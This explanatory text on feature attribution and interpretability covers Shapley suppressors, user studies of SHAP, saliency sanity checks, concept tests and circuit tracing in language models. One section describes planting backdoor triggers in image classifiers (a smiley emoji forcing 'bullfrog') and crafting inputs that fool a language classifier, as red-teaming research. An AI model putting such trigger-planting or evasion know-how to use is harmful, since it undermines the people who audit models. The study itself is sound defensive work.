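Researchers also use feature scores to look for causes, for example by training a model to predict a disease and then asking which features matter most. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can go wrong even with two features. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading follows a simplified formula:

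glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise.

Suppose the reading is 125. The doctor would expect this from a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, since 85 + 40 = 125. A healthy patient who ate nothing would have a reading of about 85, so in that case 125 suggests diabetes. With Martin and Haufe's figures for the noise and the rate of diabetes, the probability of diabetes is over 99% if the patient ate nothing and under 0.01% if the patient ate the 100 grams.

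A good model therefore has to take breakfast into account, and a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value. This score correctly describes how the model uses the information, but a reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The two are unrelated in the example.

Breakfast is what statisticians call a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own but helps to correct another feature that does. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more ordinary example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may still need a person's age to judge whether their reading is high.

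SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give scores to suppressors, and Haufe and colleagues report that counterfactuals have the same problem. Interpretable models have it too, because a linear model may need a large weight on a suppressor to make the best predictions. A hospital that replaced its black box with a readable formula could therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about age.

In a June 2026 experiment published on Bank Underground, model reviewers at the Bank of England tested how well popular methods recover the features behind an outcome. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The reviewers fitted a linear regression, a random forest,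 a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, then ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They repeated the whole process 500 times.

They compared these rankings with the true order of the weights, using a measure that equals 1 when two orders match and is near 0 when they are unrelated. With independent features, agreement was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

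The experiment compares the scores with the process that made the data, not with what each fitted model uses. If two features are correlated, a boosted model may rely partly on the less important one. A method that ranked this feature highly would then describe the model correctly, even though its ranking didn't match the process that made the data. The experiment therefore can't establish the post's conclusion that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. It does show that a ranking from a fitted model is a risky way to learn which features produced an outcome, even when the true relationship is a simple sum.

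### Do conditional and causal scores help?

Conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing features from similar cases, account for correlations. But they can give a score to a feature the model doesn't use, like the postcode in the earlier example. Haufe and colleagues also list SHAP's conditional version among the methods that give scores to suppressors.

Martin and Haufe propose a causal version. The ordinary calculation asks how much breakfast reveals about diabetes among patients whose glucose happens to be 125. Theirs asks how much it would reveal if someone set the glucose reading to 125 by hand. A reading set by hand depends on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so breakfast no longer helps to explain it. The importance of feature j alongside a set of other features S becomes

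E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where Y is the outcome and "do" means setting the features in S instead of observing them. The causal scores are then averages of these differences, with the usual Shapley weights. Breakfast gets zero.

To use this method, the researcher must already know which features affect which others. A doctor knows that breakfast raises blood glucose, but a scientist looking for unknown causes may not have a causal diagram to start from. According to a Bank Underground post, most practical machine-learning projects don't have one, and conditional and causal scores are both computationally intensive and fragile when there are many features.

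A simpler method would score each feature by how well it predicts the outcome on its own. Breakfast would again get zero, and no diagram would be necessary. Martin and Haufe object that this misses information that appears only in combinations of features. For example, an outcome might occur exactly when two yes/no features have different values. If all four combinations of values are equally common, neither feature helps predict the outcome on its own, although together they determine it.

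A Bank Underground post suggests handling correlated features by reporting scores for groups with a clear meaning, such as credit behaviour or demographics. A bank may then be able to say with some confidence that credit behaviour matters, even if it can't separate the effect of missed payments from that of late ones. But the post acknowledges that with many correlated features, even defining the groups can become a research project.

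### Checking a model for faults

Feature scores can help developers find faults even if the scores are sometimes wrong, because developers can test each suspected fault. In earlier examples, scores revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" and that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth. The best-known success, in which scores seemed to show that an image classifier relied on a photographer's watermark, is now less convincing. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores barely depend on whether a network has learned to use the watermark.

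It is riskier to treat a low score as proof that a feature is harmless. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features, A and B. If A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is "no", the output is 1.5 when B is "yes" and −0.5 when B is "no". When both are "yes", changing only B leaves the output at 1, while changing only A moves it to 1.5.

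The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. It is 1 if only A is known and 1.25 if only B is known. The Shapley values are therefore

A: ½ · (1 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1.25) = 0

B: ½ · (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25

If A were the applicant's sex, an auditor who relied on these scores would conclude that the model doesn't use it. A's score of zero is calculated correctly, but it doesn't mean that A has no effect. Learning A raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the two effects cancel out.

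A high score can also mislead an auditor. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected characteristic only to correct another feature, as when it uses age to correct blood pressure. The auditor should investigate a high score for sex, but can't conclude from the score alone that the model treats men and women unfairly.

Létoffé and colleagues try to solve the zero problem with logic. They keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features a value of 1 if fixing those features guarantees the same prediction whatever values the others take, and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, fixing A guarantees the prediction but fixing B doesn't, so A gets a score of 1 and B gets 0. A feature gets zero only if it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction.

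nuSHAP's developers compared it with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring how well the top five features matched. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant published findings that rely on SHAP. The low agreement can't show which tool was right in a given case, because the two tools measure different things. nuSHAP's guarantee is also weaker for complex models, because the tool then checks it only on a sample of inputs. There is no known fast way to calculate nuSHAP's scores exactly.

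The logic-based scores don't show what to change, either. In the loan example, each problem still scores one half under all three models. The sets used to compute the scores are more informative, because they show that either problem alone guarantees a risk of 1 under the OR model, while the AND model requires both. A lender could give the applicant those sets as rules, but reducing them to one number per feature removes the difference.

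People may not recognise a fault in a model even when an explanation reveals it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people at a large technology company examining a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, and participants found fewer than three on average.

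| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit current predictions | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases weren't enough to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| The same information in two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories for hours worked | 3 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 |

To create the missing-ages problem, Kaur and colleagues changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which caused a spike in the predictions at that age. The plots showed the spike clearly. One participant noticed it and decided that it made sense, despite having no idea why it was there. This participant was using the interpretable model, so this kind of mistake wasn't specific to SHAP. Others were suspicious of the spike, and each of the six problems was found by at least one participant. The tools could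 help with debugging, but mostly for people who investigated odd results.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

A data scientist who wants reassurance about a model may run several explanation methods and find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, so they cared which features were on the list, what order they were in, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

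Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on a model's slopes, using data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods generally disagreed more when there were more features. For the news articles, most pairs of methods ranked less than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

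Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the OR model, changing one feature at a time gives each problem a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives it ½. The first method measures the effect of a single change, and the second divides the whole risk among the problems. A user who knows this can choose the method that suits the question.

In a separate study of 25 people, about half of them from universities, a third of the responses to conflicting explanations favoured a method for its theory or because it was more recent. About another third favoured the explanation that better matched the participant's intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study reports that 86% had no principled solution, which is 12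 of these 14 people.

Choosing by intuition is especially a problem when explanations are used to justify trust. One of the data scientists in the interviews had seen two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and in the other it counted against refusing. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. If the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, choosing the sensible explanation would have hidden the fault. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

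One response is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This spares users from choosing between conflicting lists, and it may be worthwhile if the methods agree because the model has become simpler. But agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could agree perfectly and still fail to show whether a higher income would help an applicant. The paper takes no position on how much explanations are worth, and treats them as signals to use alongside other tests of a model.

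Many data scientists give explanations more weight than that. After their observations, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw output from SHAP and the rest from the additive model. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores for a single prediction represented, and more than half didn't understand them at all. Some of the people they had observed trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

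Kaur and colleagues also used the survey to test whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. They rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, so the content of the explanations made some difference. But both groups rated the model about equally ready for use, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

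## What questions about the inside of models did feature attribution leave unasked?

Feature scores describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, but not what the model represents in between or the steps it takes to compute the output. Some researchers studied those questions throughout the rise of LIME and SHAP, and by 2018 some were using attribution itself to study them, scoring parts of the network instead of its inputs. The people who didn't ask these questions were mostly those who had a particular model to explain.

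### Two programs with the same scores

Suppose two programs can each add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores all 10,000 answers in a table and looks up the right one. The other adds digit by digit from the right and carries a 1 when necessary. For 57 + 39, both return 96.

SHAP gives both programs the same scores. If every number is equally likely, the average input is 49.5 and the average total is 99. Each score is then the number's distance from the average:

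first number: 57 − 49.5 = +7.5

second number: 39 − 49.5 = −10.5

These take the average total of 99 down to 96. LIME would also treat the programs alike, because it too works only from outputs. In general, if models f and g return the same output for every input that a method tries, then

φ(f, x) = φ(g, x),

whatever happens inside them. (If the method picks inputs at random, it has to pick the same ones for both.) Yet the programs differ in ways that matter to anyone who relies on them.

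| Question | Stored table | Digit-by-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program represent? | 10,000 finished answers | Digits and a carry |
| By what steps does it reach 96? | One lookup | Two small additions and a carry |
| Do the same steps produce 58 + 39? | No, that sum has its own entry | Yes |
| What would it do with 120 + 5? | Fail, because there is no entry | Return 125 |

The AND, OR and average models in the previous section were different functions that happened to get the same scores for one applicant. The two adding programs compute the same function on every number from 0 to 99, so a better scoring rule wouldn't distinguish them.

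Nobody can try every input to a neural network, and SHAP tries only combinations of values from existing cases. If two networks agreed on every possible input, it might not matter which one a firm used, but these tests can't establish that they do. A user would discover the table's limit only by thinking to try a sum like 120 + 5, while a developer who knew about the table could predict the failure. The same goes for a single wrong entry, say for 83 + 14, which would have no effect on the scores for 57 + 39.

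### Do gradient methods look inside?

Many attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. The computer calculates it by working backwards through the network's weights, so a gradient map may seem to show something about those weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the gradient explanation as

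E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where S is the function from inputs to outputs. The gradient is therefore a property of the function, however the network computes it. A network that multiplies its input by 6 has a gradient of 6, and so does a network that multiplies by 2 and then by 3.

Some methods alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values at each layer, which tends to produce cleaner pictures. Its results depend on how the network is built as well as on the function the network computes, so they could in principle reveal more about the weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps like these depend on what a network has learned.

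"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output end. By the last stage the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

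For Integrated Gradients, the answer depended on how one compared the maps. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages, so a person looking at the map might have thought that little had changed. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method calculates

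score of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average slope between the two.

With a black baseline, the first factor is the picture itself, so a bright bird on a dark background leaves a bright shape in the map even if the slopes are random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to training a network on CT scans with random diagnoses. If the maps stayed the same, they couldn't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

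Many of the maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a network with a single layer of filters. In a uniform patch of the picture, every pixel activates the same set of units and gets the same gradient. At an edge, the set changes and so does the gradient, whatever the filters have learned. A viewer who expects the network to recognise birds by their shape may mistake a bird's outline for an explanation.

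*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed, and notes that the numerical measures and the visual impression sometimes disagreed. Passing is a low bar, since the plain gradient passes even though it can't distinguish the two networks that multiply by 6.

Failing a sanity check may not be conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply arguing that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed a revised test on images containing several objects or object parts. The original results also have little bearing on SHAP scores for a credit model, because SHAP works from the model's outputs, which random weights would change.

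### Testing for concepts

Two projects from around the same time tried to find out more about what happens between input and output. One was the concept test by Kim and colleagues from the first section. For one picture x, the test calculates

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is one layer's activations for that picture, v is the direction that represents stripes, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the output for "zebra". The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

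Two networks with identical outputs can get different concept scores, because the calculation uses the layer's activations. But the score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept that raises the output very slightly in 90 of 100 pictures scores 0.9, the same as one that raises it a lot in 90.

Kim and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them. The captions were always correct in one training set and increasingly unreliable in the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they differed on cucumbers. The concept scores closely matched these results.

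Fifty people recruited online then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the concept test. The researchers compared its scores directly with the known answer, but they judged the saliency maps by how well untrained viewers interpreted them, and they did not ask those viewers to interpret concept scores. The researchers also knew which two concepts to test. If a network had relied on the background instead, the test would not have revealed it unless someone had thought to collect examples of backgrounds.

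Kim and colleagues tested a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often rated mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). The concept test showed that the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm when it predicted level 1, although doctors associate that sign with a higher level. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. A heat map could have marked the aneurysms on one patient's retina, but someone would have had to study many maps to notice the pattern.

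### From pixels to floppy ears

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) applied attribution to the inside of the network. They suggest that earlier work had concentrated on inputs and outputs because their meaning is clear. An input is the colour of a pixel and an output is the probability of a label, but the numbers in between have no obvious meaning.

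Their solution was to generate, for each neuron in an image classifier called GoogLeNet, a picture that activates it strongly. Some of these pictures looked like floppy ears, others like dog snouts or fur. With a meaning attached to the neurons, attribution between them made sense. For a photograph of a Labrador, a user could see how much the floppy-ear detectors had contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever", using the approximation

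contribution = activation × rate at which the output rises with that activation.

The same formula gives a pixel's score if the pixel's value replaces the activation. A user could also see which detectors in earlier layers contributed to the floppy-ear detector, which pixel scores can't show.

Olah and colleagues had doubts about their own approach. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons were unusually easy to interpret, but even some of those neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A single picture involved tens of thousands of neurons, and combining them into a manageable number of groups lost information. They also acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable. They trusted attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, more than attribution back to the pixels.

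### Casper's argument and the planted triggers

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that attribution to inputs isn't very useful to engineers even when it works, because it can only show which parts of a given input a model responded to. If engineers have inputs that cause a failure, they may find what those inputs have in common by looking at how the model handles them, without attribution scores. If they have no such inputs, scores for other inputs won't help much in predicting the failure.

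Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested attribution in the easier situation, where the engineer has the inputs. They planted faults in image classifiers by retraining them on altered pictures. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph then made one classifier label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods on photographs containing such a trigger and checked whether the resulting maps highlighted it.

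Casper first measured the average difference per pixel between each map and a correct one, which had a 1 for every pixel of the trigger and a 0 everywhere else. Every method except occlusion almost always did worse than a map of all zeros. Occlusion is a simple method, about ten years old, that covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

Casper added that losing to a blank map doesn't make a map useless, because a person may spot the trigger without seeing its exact outline. The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels and the triggers 64 by 64, so a blank map is wrong on 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, an average error of 0.082. Suppose another map gives the trigger a perfect 1 but every other pixel 0.1. Its average error is

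0.1 × 46,080 / 50,176 = 0.092.

Anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once, yet it loses to the blank map. But as Casper pointed out, the blank map isn't hard to beat. A map that marked one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat it.

Later tests used other measures and ranked the methods differently. The later version of the paper by Casper and colleagues uses the correlation between each map and the correct one. The map in the example would get a perfect score on this measure. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the baseline, this time an edge detector, though LIME and one version of Shapley values did slightly better than the baseline on average.

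Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, planted similar triggers but measured how often a pixel in the trigger scored higher than a pixel outside it. Ten methods averaged 91%, compared with 50% for random scores. Occlusion was below average at 88%, and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, was best at 98%. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead measured changes in the model's output, and found gradient-based and integration-based methods the most reliable. So the blank-map result is weak evidence that attribution can't locate a trigger, and none of these rankings is a safe guide to choosing a method.

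These measures don't address the harder case, where nobody has a picture containing the trigger. For this case, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that use the network to construct pictures of possible triggers. They showed these pictures to 1,000 people as clues and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, though with the best ones people did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. These methods at least try to find failures that are missing from the data, but they were unreliable even with planted faults, which Casper and colleagues think may be easier to find than natural ones.

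Casper may underestimate how much attribution helps when the failing inputs are available. In the newsgroup example, a developer could have discovered the classifier's reliance on "Posting" by counting words, but LIME showed which of the thousands of words to count. Casper credited attribution with one success in finding something new. In that work, from 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues scored the words in a text to help people find promising changes and write inputs that fooled a language classifier. The search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to texts they already had.

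### Were the questions really unasked?

Research on the inside of networks is at least as old as LIME. In a Google post, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace their work to 2015, when early attempts to visualise what networks had learned produced the psychedelic images known as DeepDream. By 2017 they were showing what individual neurons did. In 2023 and 2024, papers on mechanistic interpretability were about as common as papers on feature attribution at the main machine-learning conferences.

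This research had a different purpose from most of the explanations that firms produced. A bank that had to tell an applicant why it had refused them, for example, had little use for knowing that a neuron detected floppy ears. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish between studying a model's internals to understand deep learning and producing explanations for people who have to act on them. They mainly criticize the second kind of work, and warn that a successful picture of a model's internal representations may still fail to guide anyone's decision.

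Many banks also had models with little inside to find. A weighted sum has no intermediate steps, and its gradient, as Adebayo and colleagues note, is just the weights. A boosted model contains thousands of conditions, but each concerns a named column. A developer can also predict its behaviour in some untested situations from the list of split points, without looking for hidden concepts. If the highest income at which any tree splits is $200,000, the model treats an income of $2 million exactly like one of $201,000. There may be more to find in neural networks trained on tables, such as TabPFN, where researchers have begun to look for intermediate calculations.

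### Attribution inside language models

Language models have far more internal structure to find, and attribution has become one of the main tools for studying it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained artificial units to imitate part of the calculation in each layer of a language model. Only a few of these units are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable idea. Researchers call the units features. The term "internal features" distinguishes them from inputs, although they are part of a stand-in for the model's internal calculation.

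For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then hold certain parts of the model fixed, including its attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. The effect of internal feature s on a later internal feature t becomes a simple product:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The effects on t add up to its total input. There is no joint effect to divide, as there was with the 40-point penalty for short residence and high debt, because holding the other parts fixed has made the relationship linear. Ameisen and colleagues draw the results as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

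One graph shows how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Ordinary feature attribution could give "Dallas" a high score, but it couldn't show whether the model had represented Texas as an intermediate step. In the graph, "Dallas" activates internal features for Texas, which activate others that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe this example in an account of attempts to replicate the method behind the graph. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

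Experiments give some evidence that the graphs describe real causes. When Ameisen and colleagues altered internal features, the effects were generally consistent with the graphs. In another model, Llama, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. For example, "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Altering those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

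We can be less sure that the stand-in takes the same steps as the model. On test prompts that excluded the easiest cases, the best stand-in for an 18-layer model chose the same next word or word fragment only half the time. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but they warn that matching outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism. The stored table and the digit-by-digit program also had matching outputs, so the experiments with altered internal features are needed to check the mechanism.

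The graphs may be misleading about addition, for example. Graphs for sums such as 57 + 39 contain what Lindsey and colleagues call "lookup table features", which respond to particular combinations of numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them with a kind of trigonometry, a much more general procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the stand-in breaks such structures into separate pieces. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how a model adds numbers in general.

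The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns that they hold fixed. When a model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it acted mainly through attention. In many other cases, according to Lindsey and colleagues, the corrections account for so much of the graph that nobody can trace the important steps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

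Even a successful graph takes work to read. Removing the weakest parts typically cuts the number of internal features by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) similarly keeps the internal features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, human experts still work out the final explanation from each graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label the graphs. The annotations were useful, but the study covered 15 reference graphs from one model, and its method of grouping internal features ignored their positions in the prompt.

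Some recent work starts with a specific claim that an experiment could refute. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan their rhymes. A model counts as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. Scores for the words in the prompt could not establish either condition.

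Researchers have also tried using the graphs to correct a model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators, including SD3.5-medium, which tended to give objects certain colours. Using internal features chosen with the graph corrected this tendency more often than using features chosen because they were active at the same time. It also ruined the object less often, though it still ruined a third of the objects.
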